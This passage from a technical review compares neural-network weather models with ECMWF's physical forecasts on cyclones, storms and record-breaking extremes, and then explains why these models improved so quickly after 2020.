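Global average scores are a poor measure of how well a model forecasts dangerous weather, because such weather covers only a small part of the map on any given day. In tests on tropical cyclones, the networks often matched or beat HRES at predicting where a storm would go, but most of them underestimated its strength. Results for heat, cold and wind depend heavily on how researchers score the forecasts. As of October 2026, researchers still disagreed about the networks' forecasts of record-breaking weather.

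### Where a cyclone goes

The networks are good at forecasting the wind patterns, thousands of kilometres across, that mainly determine a cyclone's track. Its intensity depends on a core of low pressure and very strong wind that may span only a few cells of a 28 km grid.

Bi and colleagues compared Pangu-Weather with HRES on 88 named cyclones of 2018. Pangu-Weather's average position error was 120 km three days ahead and 196 km five days ahead, compared with 162 km and 272 km for HRES. Their best-known example is Typhoon Yutu, which struck the Philippines at the end of October. Pangu-Weather predicted that path two days before HRES, which had at first forecast a turn to the north-east. Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on storms from 2018 to 2021 and found that it predicted their positions significantly more accurately than HRES from 18 hours to 4.75 days ahead.

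Pangu-Weather's lead over the IFS nearly disappeared when ECMWF reran the 2018 season with both models starting from the operational analysis. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's position errors were larger during the first day and slightly smaller beyond day 2, but the differences were not statistically significant. Part of Pangu-Weather's small advantage after day 2 came from the IFS's tendency to move cyclones too slowly.

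An average position error covers only the storms that a forecast contains. ECMWF also counted how many of the observed cyclones were present in each model:

| Storms | Observed | IFS, start | IFS, day 5 | Pangu-Weather, start | Pangu-Weather, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107 | 105 | 86 | 95 | 61 |
| Hurricane strength | 51 | 49 | 34 | 46 | 33 |
| Weaker | 56 | 56 | 52 | 49 | 28 |

Weaker storms account for nearly all of the shortfall at day 5. Pangu-Weather was already missing ten of the IFS's storms when the forecast began, presumably because its coarser grid had smoothed them out, and it lost many more during the forecast.

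Newer networks have a clearer lead in forecasting tracks. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) scored network ensembles on the probability each gave to the storm's actual position. For 2025, they compared ECMWF's ensemble with GenCast and with FGN, the Google network behind the WeatherNext 2 forecasts. FGN scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did so on 78%. These scores again cover only the ensemble members in which the storm appears, but this time the storm appeared in more of the networks' members than the physical model's. On average, it was present in 79% of FGN's members and 66% of ECMWF's.

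### Why the storms come out too weak

FourCastNet produced the first neural-network forecast of a famous hurricane, Michael, which grew from a tropical depression to a category 5 storm and reached Florida within about 72 hours in October 2018. The forecast looked encouraging because it predicted a rapid fall in the storm's central pressure, but Pathak and colleagues called for more rigorous studies before anyone relied on such forecasts.

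In ECMWF's rerun, which was one such study, Pangu-Weather predicted intensity much less accurately than position. Its central pressures were clearly too high, its pressure gradients too weak and its strongest winds too slow. These errors have three likely causes.

The coarser grid is one reason for the larger pressure errors. The ERA5 forecasts, made with a 2016 version of the IFS on a grid of about 30 km, also had larger errors than the operational IFS on its 9 km grid. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues attribute most of that difference to resolution and the rest to improvements in the IFS.

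The second cause is the training data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would do the same. But this doesn't fully explain Pangu-Weather's errors, because the ERA5 forecasts start from the same weak storms on nearly the same grid as Pangu-Weather and still predicted central pressure better at every lead time after the start. The remaining error probably comes from training Pangu-Weather for a low average error, which favours a smooth, weak storm when the position is uncertain.

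That third cause can't be the whole explanation either, because GenCast and FGN, which learned to produce many sharp forecasts, still underestimate peak winds. Chalumeau and colleagues compared them with HRES's starting states, which contain stronger cyclones than ERA5. Both networks had received extra training on those states, yet their storms stayed about as strong as those in ERA5. ECMWF's ensemble was within 10% of the starting states on average. Although FGN underestimated the strength of storms, it located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble did.

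Google's WeatherNext Cyclones suggests that better training data can compensate for a coarse grid. Google trained it on global analyses and a database that records the actual strength of past cyclones. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts of track, intensity and size for storms from 2023 to 2025 gained an average of at least a day of lead time over the leading operational models. Its input data were far coarser than those of regional hurricane models. The tendency of the 2022 and 2023 networks to forecast cyclones that were too weak was therefore not an inherent limit of the method.

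### Winter storms

Machine-learning forecasts of Storm Ciarán were also more accurate on position than on strength. Charlton-Perez and colleagues compared forecasts from four networks, including Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, with those from physical models. The networks captured the storm's path and overall structure well, but all four underestimated its peak winds, and none reproduced the sharp temperature contrast along the front that wrapped around its centre. Strong winds in such a storm can be confined to a narrow band, so a forecaster relying on the networks could have predicted the right track but issued too mild a warning.

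*Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* examined several storms that hit the United Kingdom in February 2020. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast surface winds about as well as, or better than, the mean of ECMWF's ensemble. All three tended to make the storms too weak, especially beyond five to seven days. Averaging an ensemble weakens its storms, which makes the mean an easy benchmark to match for storm strength, so this result does not contradict the one for Ciarán.

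Single storms are a weak basis for general conclusions. In a presentation of *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which neural networks forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that summer's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

### Atmospheric rivers, heat and cold

In a test on larger samples, Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on atmospheric rivers, which bring much of the heavy rain on the west coast of North America. Forecasters identify these rivers by how much water vapour the wind carries through the whole column of air. GraphCast's errors in this quantity were about 25% lower than those of HRES at short lead times and 10% lower at long ones. GraphCast was not trained specifically for the task, because the quantity can be calculated from its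 wind and humidity forecasts. A lower average error does not necessarily mean better warnings, and Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that the ranking of models on atmospheric rivers depends on the measure.

Lam and colleagues tested how well GraphCast and HRES predicted extreme heat, defined as temperatures in the top 2% for the place and time of year. They measured precision, the share of forecast events that happened, and recall, the share of actual events that the model forecast. Forecasting events more readily usually raises recall but lowers precision, so they varied how readily each model forecast an event and compared the two measures across that range. GraphCast did better than HRES five and ten days ahead, and HRES did slightly better 12 hours ahead.

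Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF found that Pangu-Weather distinguished hot days from others better than the IFS did six days ahead at European weather stations in the summer of 2022. They counted a day as hot if it was above a given percentile, calculated separately for the forecasts and the measurements to remove any constant bias. The difference was statistically significant between the 75th and 90th percentiles, which represent warm weather more than extreme heat.

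In winter, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's IFS were about equally good at predicting cold days, but neither forecast temperatures as low as the lowest observed. Sodankylä in northern Finland recorded −29 °C on 22 February 2023. Pangu-Weather gave an earlier hint of the cold than the IFS, but both forecasts were much too warm.

### The case against the networks on record-breaking weather

A network still has hundreds of similar examples to learn from for the top 2% of days. Zhang and colleagues examined more extreme cases. For every land point outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then collected all cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these are neighbouring points in the same heatwave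 or storm, so the number of independent events is far smaller.

Across all weather on land in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all had lower wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had lower errors than all three at nearly all lead times, with the largest advantage in the first days of the forecast.

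The networks predicted too few records and underestimated the severity of those that occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolating beyond the range of their training data. A physical model does not have this limit, because its equations hold at 45 °C as they do at 40 °C.

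The main comparison used ERA5 as the truth for the networks and ECMWF's operational analysis for HRES. For the heat and cold records found in ERA5, the operational analysis was slightly less extreme, which made the task easier for HRES. In a second test, the team ran versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from operational analyses and scored them against the same data as HRES, but HRES still performed better.

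### The forecaster's dilemma

Biegert and colleagues objected in June 2026 that choosing cases by their outcome distorts the comparison, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A score that covers only days when an extreme occurred never penalizes false alarms, so it rewards models that forecast extremes too often.

Suppose a place's record high is 40 °C. Of 100 summer days, 10 reach 42 °C and the other 90 reach 36 °C. Forecasters can recognize a risky weather pattern on 10 of the 100 days. Five of those 10 days reach 42 °C, as do 5 of the remaining 90. The table compares three forecasters, with all errors in °C.

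| Forecaster | Forecast | RMSE on the 10 record days | RMSE on all 100 days | Weighted potential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 42 °C every day | 0 | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| Bold | 42 °C on risky days, 36 °C otherwise | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| Averager | 39 °C on risky days, 36.3 °C otherwise | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.14 |

A forecaster who predicts a record every day gets a perfect score on record days without knowing anything about the weather. Two forecasters with the same information can also score differently. One predicts the average outcome for each kind of day, as squared-error training teaches a network to do, and so never predicts a record. The other makes bolder forecasts and scores better on record days but worse over the whole summer.

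The last column shows the kind of score that Biegert and colleagues propose. As with the potential CRPS, they first convert each forecast into probabilities, but they then count only the part of the error above a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t(F,y) = \int_t^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

As before, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value up to $z$, and $y$ is the outcome. The score includes days without an extreme, because any probability the forecast puts above the threshold on those days adds to the error. In the example, the conversion gives both the bold forecaster and the averager a 50% chance of a record on risky days and about 6% on other days, so their scores are equal. The alarmist's forecasts never vary, so the conversion can only turn them into a constant 10% chance, which scores worse.

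For 2020 forecasts, with all models judged against ERA5, this score reversed the result for records. GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time and for every type of record and variable tested (temperature, wind, sea-level pressure and rain). FuXi also usually beat HRES. With the threshold at the 99th percentile instead, FuXi was the best model in 28% of all cases, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%.

### What each side can show

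Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the objection and gave three replies. The first was that the models have similar errors over all weather, so none of them seems to forecast extremes too often. The errors are indeed similar, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the bold forecaster and the averager in the example also have similar errors overall.

Their second reply is stronger. They drew precision and recall curves for records, shifting each model's forecasts up or down so that it predicted records more or less often. This can compensate for a model that merely predicts records too rarely, and HRES still did better than all three networks. But they used the same adjustment everywhere, scaled by how much the local forecasts vary, and checked HRES against a different ground truth than the networks. Biegert and colleagues corrected each model separately at every grid point and used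 the same ground truth for all.

Third, they looked only at cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, which avoids selecting cases by outcome. HRES again had smaller errors, although there were far fewer cases to compare.

The weighted potential score also has a serious limitation. It measures how informative a forecast could have been to someone who already knew the best way to correct it, because the method finds the correction from the same year that it scores. In real use, the correction would have to be learned from past weather. Because the method uses only values that have already occurred, it could not assign any probability to a value beyond the past record, and every model would get the same score on records. Biegert and colleagues did test corrections learned from 2018 and 2019 on forecasts for 2020, and Pangu-Weather and HRES largely kept their ranking at the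 99th percentile. For record-breaking values, their result shows that the networks' forecasts contain useful information, but not that a forecaster could have extracted it in time.

The two sides then worked together on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, published in October 2026. Zhang, Biegert and two colleagues tested three networks and HRES on records set in 2022. The third network was Microsoft's Aurora. All four models started from the same analyses and were judged against the same reference data. The table shows how often each model missed a record or raised a false alarm, over lead times from one to ten days. A ratio of 1 means the model forecast as many records as occurred.

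| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that were false alarms | Heat records forecast / observed | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records forecast / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

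The objection applies well to heat records. HRES forecast about 1.5 times as many as occurred, and nearly two thirds of its warnings were wrong. Scoring only the observed records leaves out those false alarms.

The results differed for wind, where HRES forecast about the right number of records, missed far fewer than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather, and was right more often when it did forecast one. Someone using the forecasts as issued would have had no reason to prefer either network for wind records. The reference data came from ECMWF's own system, which may have helped HRES a little, but the gap in missed records is large.

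The ranking depended on the score used. HRES was generally best when only observed records were counted. With the weighted potential score, it led at short lead times but no longer beat the networks consistently. With a third score, a squared error that counts only the part beyond the record, HRES came last at longer lead times. This third score penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. With a record of 40 °C, the penalty for forecasting 41 °C when 39 °C occurs is three times the penalty for forecasting 39 °C when 41 °C occurs. Biegert and colleagues point out that the score may not suit users for whom a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm. They also found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differed mainly in how readily they forecast one.

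### Ensembles beyond the record

Comparing ensembles avoids much of this argument, because both kinds of model then produce probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expected that networks producing ensembles would probably have the same trouble with record-breaking weather, because they learn from the same ERA5 data. Two tests on 2022 weather contradict this for temperature.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of heat over land from the operational versions of GenCast and FGN with those from ECMWF's ensemble. Three days ahead, GenCast's and FGN's errors in the probability of a record were 21% and 24% lower than the ensemble's. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the networks. Statistically correcting ECMWF's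 ensemble closed that gap but improved its probabilities by only 14%. Measured at 5,778 weather stations, the networks' advantage over the uncorrected ensemble was smaller but still clear.

They also found that HRES had a much lower error on observed heat records than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble. Both come from the same physical model, so an inability to extrapolate can't explain the difference. The ensemble mean is an average, and training a network to minimize squared error pushes its forecasts toward an average too. This is good evidence that much of the networks' deficit on heat records comes from averaging.

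Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four neural-network ensembles against ECMWF's ensemble on record heat, cold and wind. They also address the errors that Zhang and colleagues had interpreted as a limit, which grow as events become more extreme. When evaluation is restricted to extreme outcomes, even an ideal forecast of the average has larger errors for the more extreme ones. If the average of all possible outcomes is 38 °C, a forecast of 38 °C is 4 °C too low on days that reach 42 °C and 6 °C too low on days that reach 44 °C.

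When scored against ERA5, all four networks beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. Two days ahead, their weighted errors for heat were 18 to 34% lower than the ensemble's at the record itself, and 55 to 62% lower at a threshold two standard deviations above it (based on the year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum). But only 28 cases of actual heat reached the higher threshold, and nearly all of the improvement there came from days when no such heat occurred. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Part of that excess may reflect systematic differences between ERA5 and the newer IFS.

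Three of the four networks were better at forecasting winds at the record level, but two of them lost this advantage at long lead times for winds further above the record. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse throughout.

The choice of reference data matters more when forecasts are judged on record-breaking weather than on ordinary weather. Wessel and colleagues counted roughly 623,000 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 796,000 in the states from which HRES starts, but only 317,000 appeared in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi beat HRES on temperature records two days ahead if ERA5 was the reference, but HRES beat all three if its own starting states were. On observed wind records, HRES had the lower error with either reference. The evidence that single-forecast networks are worse than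 HRES on records is therefore much stronger for wind than for heat or cold.

### Weather stronger than any in the training data

Predicting a local record does not always require a network to go beyond its training data, because the network has learned from the whole globe and a temperature that is unprecedented in one place may be common in another. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two kinds of unprecedented event. A regional gray swan exceeds anything in the local training data, but similar weather at least as strong has occurred elsewhere. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data.

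The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought more rain than the region had received in the models' training data. In ERA5, a 100 by 100 km area around the city received 60 mm in 12 hours, while the maximum in the training years was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm, while FuXi got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the storm well.

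Sun and colleagues found many storms of the same type in the training data, elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, with as much rain or more. They think GraphCast and AIFS learned patterns from those storms and used those patterns to forecast the Dubai storm, which they call translocation. Additional training on altered data and an analysis of which regions influence the forecast support this, and they found no sign that the networks had extrapolated from weaker local storms. A conclusive test would require retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the stronger storms, which would take a great deal of computing.

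Members of the same team had done that experiment in 2025 by removing all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. The resulting network could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the network could still forecast category 5 storms in that ocean, evidently because it had learned from strong cyclones in other oceans.

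This experiment is the clearest evidence of a real limit, because the researchers controlled the network's training data. It tested only one network, which gives single forecasts, and nobody has yet published the same experiment for the newer ensemble networks. The ensemble networks' good results on local heat records don't show whether they have the same limit, because for most of those records their training data already included hotter weather from somewhere else.

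## Why the models improved so fast

In 2020 and 2021, several specialists doubted that networks trained on past weather would soon rival ECMWF's forecasts, mostly because they thought there was too little data. GraphCast then beat HRES after training on the same archive, so the archive alone can't explain the sudden progress. The biggest change was that researchers began to train networks to predict nearly the whole state of the atmosphere in short steps, whereas the best network of 2020 had predicted a few fields several days ahead. More computing power, better training methods and new entrants to the field also contributed. Network design seems to have mattered less.

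### What specialists expected

Chantry and colleagues recall that ECMWF staff had judged the approach "not a wise investment". In 2021, ECMWF published a ten-year roadmap for machine learning. In 2023, the same staff wrote that they had more directions to add to it.

Researchers doubted that there was enough training data because successive hours of weather are nearly alike. In the original WeatherBench paper, Rasp and colleagues counted about 350,000 hourly states in 40 years of ERA5, but if a new situation arises once a day, only about 15,000 independent examples remain. They couldn't say whether that was enough to train a complex network without overfitting, or memorizing the examples.

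Rasp and Thuerey then looked for evidence by training networks to forecast three days ahead. The networks had 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels per layer, so each had about four times as many parameters as the one before. The larger networks made better forecasts, but the gains shrank and the overfitting grew. Rasp and Thuerey inferred that the amount of training data probably limits skill, and judged that the networks were unlikely to catch up with the best physical models because too little data exists. When their group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) announced the work, it called further improvement "very difficult" with the data then available.

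They also cited the Oxford physicist Tim Palmer, who argued on theoretical grounds in *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020) that AI was "extremely unlikely" to replace physical models in the medium range. He did not believe it would ever compete seriously at seven to ten days. He cited an estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two states of the northern hemisphere that match to within observational error. He added that the small features that most affect a forecast a week later account for very little of the variation in past weather, so a network trained on a limited record would tend to miss them.

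In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021) asked whether neural networks could replace the entire chain from raw observations through data assimilation to the finished forecast. They concluded that this would take "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". The system would have to handle missing and biased measurements, processes on many scales, and extremes so rare that any one place in Germany has fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain in a decade. No existing method could handle all of these at once. They did not rule out that physical models might one day become obsolete, and they complained that some sceptics had drawn conclusions about all neural networks from experiments with very simple ones.

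### Why 40 years of data were enough

Palmer's first argument applies to a method that searches the past for a matching hemisphere. A network that forecasts six hours ahead doesn't need one, because the weather at a point then depends mostly on its surroundings. Suppose that matching the whole hemisphere takes $M$ weather situations, and that the hemisphere consists of $n$ regions that vary independently. Matching one region then takes only

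$$M_{\text{region}} = M^{1/n}$$

situations. At one new situation a day, 10³⁰ years contain about 4 × 10³² of them. With ten regions, the tenth root is about 1,800, or five years of records. (Ten is an invented figure, and real neighbouring regions are not independent, so the result shows only how quickly the requirement falls.) A network also interpolates between examples instead of looking for an exact match. Keisler describes his model in these terms and argues that patterns covering a small area and a short time are simpler to interpolate between.

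His model and Rasp and Thuerey's make a useful comparison because they had nearly the same number of parameters and were trained on nearly the same number of years of ERA5 data. The values per parameter in the table are estimates from the published dimensions.

| | Rasp and Thuerey, direct network | Keisler |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 6 million | 6.7 million |
| Years of ERA5 for training | 37 | 36 |
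| Numbers predicted per example | about 6,000 | about 5 million |
| Step | 3 or 5 days at once | 6 hours, repeated |
| Target values per parameter | about 330 | about 80,000 |
| Overfitting | clear | none seen |

Both networks were trained on about the same number of weather situations, but Keisler's predicted some 800 times as many numbers for each one. Neighbouring values are similar, so the extra numbers did not provide 800 times as much information. Still, the network's errors on years it had not been trained on were indistinguishable from its errors on the training years.

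The shorter step probably helped too. Rasp and Thuerey had found that overfitting got worse with lead time. They reasoned that the same starting weather can lead to many outcomes five days later, so a network needs more examples to learn the average outcome. After six hours, the possible outcomes are still similar. The limit they found applied to networks that forecast several days ahead in one step on a coarse grid, but not to networks that move in short steps with a fuller description of the atmosphere.

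A later model shows that the data available in 2020 could have supported much better forecasts. In *Scaling transformer neural networks for skillful and reliable medium-range weather forecasting*, Nguyen, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained Stormer, a fairly standard vision transformer, on ERA5 at a spacing of 1.4 degrees, using five variables at 13 levels and four at the surface. WeatherBench had offered all of these variables except sea-level pressure, on the same grid and levels, since 2020. By the team's count, Stormer used about 190 times less data than Pangu-Weather and 90 times less than GraphCast, although its data covered almost the same years.

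On forecasts for 2020, Stormer matched or beat Pangu-Weather through day 5 and was slightly behind GraphCast over the same period. From day 6 it beat both, and by day 14 its errors were 10 to 20% lower than GraphCast's. The long-range lead overstates Stormer's skill, because each forecast was the average of 32 runs that reached the same lead time through different combinations of steps. Averaging lowers RMSE by smoothing, but it helps much less in the first few days, when the runs still agree, so the early results are better evidence that a 1.4-degree archive was enough.

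FourCastNet used the full 0.25-degree grid, but it had only 20 variables and was trained on rollouts of only two steps. At day 5, its Z500 forecasts were little better than Rasp and Thuerey's. A fine grid was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good large-scale scores, though forecasts of cyclones and local wind do need one.

Palmer's second argument has held up better. Networks trained on squared error do miss the rapid growth of tiny disturbances, as the experiments on the butterfly effect showed. But this reduced their accuracy much less than he expected. Within three years of his essay, GraphCast had lower Z500 errors than HRES out to ten days. Palmer cared mainly about the probabilities of severe weather and thought single forecasts unscientific, so the success of ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble in 2025 is a more direct answer to him.

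### Computing power

The teams used very different amounts of computing. The table lists the processors and time used for each model's final training run. The Pangu-Weather figures come from Nguyen and colleagues. The last row is a plain transformer from *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Processors | Time | Processor-days |
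|---|---|---|---|
| Rasp and Thuerey, one network | 1 consumer graphics card | about 1 day | 1 |
| Keisler | 1 A100 | 5.5 days | 5.5 |
| Pangu-Weather, four networks | 192 V100s | 60 days | 11,520 |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4s | 28 days | 896 |
| FengWu | 32 graphics processors | 17 days | 544 |
| FuXi, all networks | 8 graphics processors | about 7 days | 58 |
| Stormer | 128 A100s | under 1 day | under 128 |
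| Subramanian and colleagues | 32 A100s | about 6 hours | 8 |

The processors differ in speed, and the V100 is older and slower than the A100, so the last column allows only rough comparisons.

Keisler's run cost about $370. Many university groups could have paid for that, so a lack of money for computing doesn't explain why nobody had built such a model before. His model outperformed the earlier networks and mostly beat the American physical model. This is strong evidence that the first large improvement came from a better way of setting up the problem.

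Keisler's model was still generally less accurate than ECMWF's, and the first networks reported to have lower errors than the IFS used roughly 160 to 2,000 times as many processor-days. Closing the rest of the gap did not require a large company's resources, though. Half a year after GraphCast, FuXi beat HRES with 58 processor-days. The 2026 transformer was on a par with GraphCast after only eight, which would cost about $540 at the price Keisler paid.

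GraphCast took so many processor-days to train partly because its design suits the hardware poorly. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that training it took about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, about 17 times the 6 × 10¹⁹ for their own network. GraphCast needed more than 100 times as many processor-days. Passing messages along the edges of a graph requires moving a lot of data in and out of memory, during which the processor's arithmetic units sit idle. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues found that GraphCast reached 1% of peak speed on newer H100 processors, while Aurora, Microsoft's transformer-based model, reached 37%.

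The runs that used little computing came later, however, when their developers already knew which variables, step lengths and losses worked. Figures for final runs also leave out the computing used to find this out. Yu and colleagues used more than 430,000 processor-hours, or about 18,000 processor-days, on their experiments. A large budget probably helped the companies succeed sooner, because they could try more ideas at full scale.

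Memory may have been a tighter limit than speed. In 2020 Rasp and colleagues warned that a competitive model would need fine grids, which would strain the memory of graphics processors, and that developers might have to train on several processors at once. Rasp and Thuerey left out experiments with finer grids and larger networks, calling them technically very challenging. The companies had engineers who routinely dealt with such problems.

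### How much the design mattered

Within about a year, developers reported lower errors than ECMWF's main forecast with three different designs: a graph network, a three-dimensional transformer and a transformer with separate encoders. They had taken most of the components from image recognition and from simulations of other physical systems. The success of such different designs suggests that no single invention was decisive.

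Comparing published models can't show how much the type of network matters, because the models also differ in data, variables and training. *Comparing and Contrasting DLWP Backbones on Navier-Stokes and Atmospheric Dynamics* (2024; DLWP stands for deep learning weather prediction) removes these differences by comparing the main types of network with equal numbers of parameters and the same training procedure and variables. No type did best on every test, but designs made for weather, including those of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, helped keep long forecasts stable.

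Yu and colleagues retrained five models on ERA5 at 0.25 degrees under equal conditions and recorded how the error fell as training went on. For each model, it followed a power law:

$$L(D) = \alpha D^{-\beta}$$

where $L$ is the squared error of six-hour forecasts on a year held back from training. $D$ is the amount of data the network has processed, and a state counts again each time the network sees it. A larger $\beta$ means faster improvement. It was 0.51 for Aurora, 0.46 for ECMWF's AIFS, 0.43 for Pangu-Weather, 0.36 for GraphCast and 0.34 for the spherical successor to FourCastNet. Processing ten times as much data therefore divided the error by 3.2 for Aurora and by 2.3 for GraphCast.

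These differences are substantial, but which design looks best depends on how long the developer trains it and which variable matters. GraphCast had the lowest error after training on 30 terabytes of data, while Aurora had the lowest after 100. GraphCast was also best at predicting temperature at 2 m, and Aurora was best at predicting wind at 10 m.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* goes further and ranks design last, behind the loss, the data and the training method. It cites as evidence that different designs share more than 58% of the variance of their errors even at day 15. This is weaker support than it seems, partly because each error is a forecast minus the same real weather. Even two forecasts unrelated to each other and to the outcome would have errors with a correlation of 0.5, if their highs and lows were of realistic strength. The networks also learned from the same archive,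 which could give them common faults.

Experiments that change one part of a model are more informative. When researchers in Karlsruhe replaced Pangu-Weather's three-dimensional design with a two-dimensional one, the loss rose by only about 3%. The long edges in GraphCast's mesh mattered more. Without them, GraphCast would not have beaten HRES on geopotential in the first five days of the forecast. A design can therefore still hold a model back, for example by carrying information across the globe too slowly, but the differences between designs that avoid such faults are fairly small.

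### What better training added

The 2026 transformer also indicates how much the training method contributed, because its developers kept the rest of the design simple. They treated the pressure levels as channels of a flat map, gave every variable the same weight and left out the position tables of earlier transformers. One version was trained only on single six-hour steps, for little more than one pass through the archive, and still beat HRES on the variables shown for 2020.

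The iterated network in the first WeatherBench tests had diverged after similar training, but it had only two fields and about 300,000 parameters. This network had 71 fields and far more parameters. A network can therefore produce a stable forecast without a long training rollout if it is large enough and receives a full description of the atmosphere.

Rollouts improved the scores. Subramanian and colleagues added four-step rollouts during the cooldown, the last 5% of training, when the parameter adjustments shrink to zero. A larger version of their model then matched GraphCast, and eight-step rollouts narrowed the remaining gap at long lead times. The energy spectra show that some of the gain came from smoothing the forecasts.

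When Christopher Subich retrained GraphCast, training it on three-day rollouts instead of single steps lowered the five-day Z500 error by 8%. By comparison, Pangu-Weather's five-day error was about 40% below that of Rasp and Thuerey's network, although the grids and test years differ. Rollouts therefore explain only a modest part of the progress since 2020, but they could explain much of the models' final lead over HRES, which was 7 to 14% for GraphCast.

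Smaller choices added up too. Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of Stormer one at a time and compared the results:

- Predicting the change in the weather was consistently more accurate than predicting the new state, perhaps because the network no longer has to reproduce everything that stays the same.
- Giving more weight to levels near the ground, as GraphCast does, improved the forecasts they examined.
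- Training on a random mixture of 6-, 12- and 24-hour steps beat any single step length, though the mixture also allowed them to average several forecasts.

Neither Keisler's scaling of the errors nor these other ideas needed new mathematics or more data, and a team could copy any of them from a paper in days.

### Whether more scale still helps

Larger networks made better forecasts, as expected if size had driven the progress, but only up to a point. Stormer improved with each increase in size across three networks. It also improved when Nguyen and colleagues cut the map into smaller patches, which takes more computing but adds no new weather data.

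Subramanian and colleagues looked for the limit. They fixed a number of arithmetic operations and trained networks of many sizes within it, so that a larger network saw fewer examples. For each budget, one size gave the lowest error. They repeated this for budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations and found that the best size $N$ and the best number of examples $S$ grow with the budget $C$ as

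$$N \propto C^{0.584}, \qquad S \propto C^{0.431}$$

With ten times as much computing, the network should be 3.8 times as large and train on 2.7 times as many examples. Yu and colleagues, who used less computing, concluded instead that extra computing should go more into longer training than into larger networks. The two groups also disagree about whether wide or deep networks are better, so these rules probably depend on the range of computing tested and the network's design.

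Subramanian and colleagues also used their formula to plan two larger runs, with networks of 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters. Both networks were less accurate than predicted, most likely because they had begun to memorize the archive, which they had passed through about 6 and 14 times respectively. Measures against memorization narrowed the gap between the largest network's error on training data and its error on new data, but its error was still higher than predicted.

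In 2020, researchers expected a shortage of data to keep networks well below the accuracy of ECMWF's forecast, HRES. The shortage is real, but it became a serious obstacle only after networks had surpassed HRES.

### A common test and new entrants

Rasp and colleagues designed WeatherBench to speed up research. They argued that a shared data set and a clear score make methods comparable, encourage competition, and let people from other fields work on the problem, as the image collections MNIST and ImageNet had done for computer vision. Schultz and colleagues also saw the lack of such benchmarks as a major gap in meteorology and named WeatherBench as an exception.

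Events fit this account well, though they can't show how long the same progress would have taken without the benchmark. Keisler, who worked alone, took his two main competitors' scores from the WeatherBench website and built his model with existing software packages for graph networks and spherical grids. Chantry and colleagues credit the benchmark with opening the problem to researchers from many backgrounds.

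The technology companies then shortened the time between an idea and its full-scale test. Google DeepMind released GraphCast ten months after Keisler's preprint, using the same basic design on a grid about 16 times as dense. Preprints let every team see its rivals' work within weeks. Nvidia and Huawei also published their trained networks, and ECMWF staff built a tool that runs them from ECMWF's own data. As a result, an independent test of Pangu-Weather appeared only eight months after its preprint. Other groups could build on a published network without paying to train it again, as Subich did with GraphCast.

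### What made the task favourable

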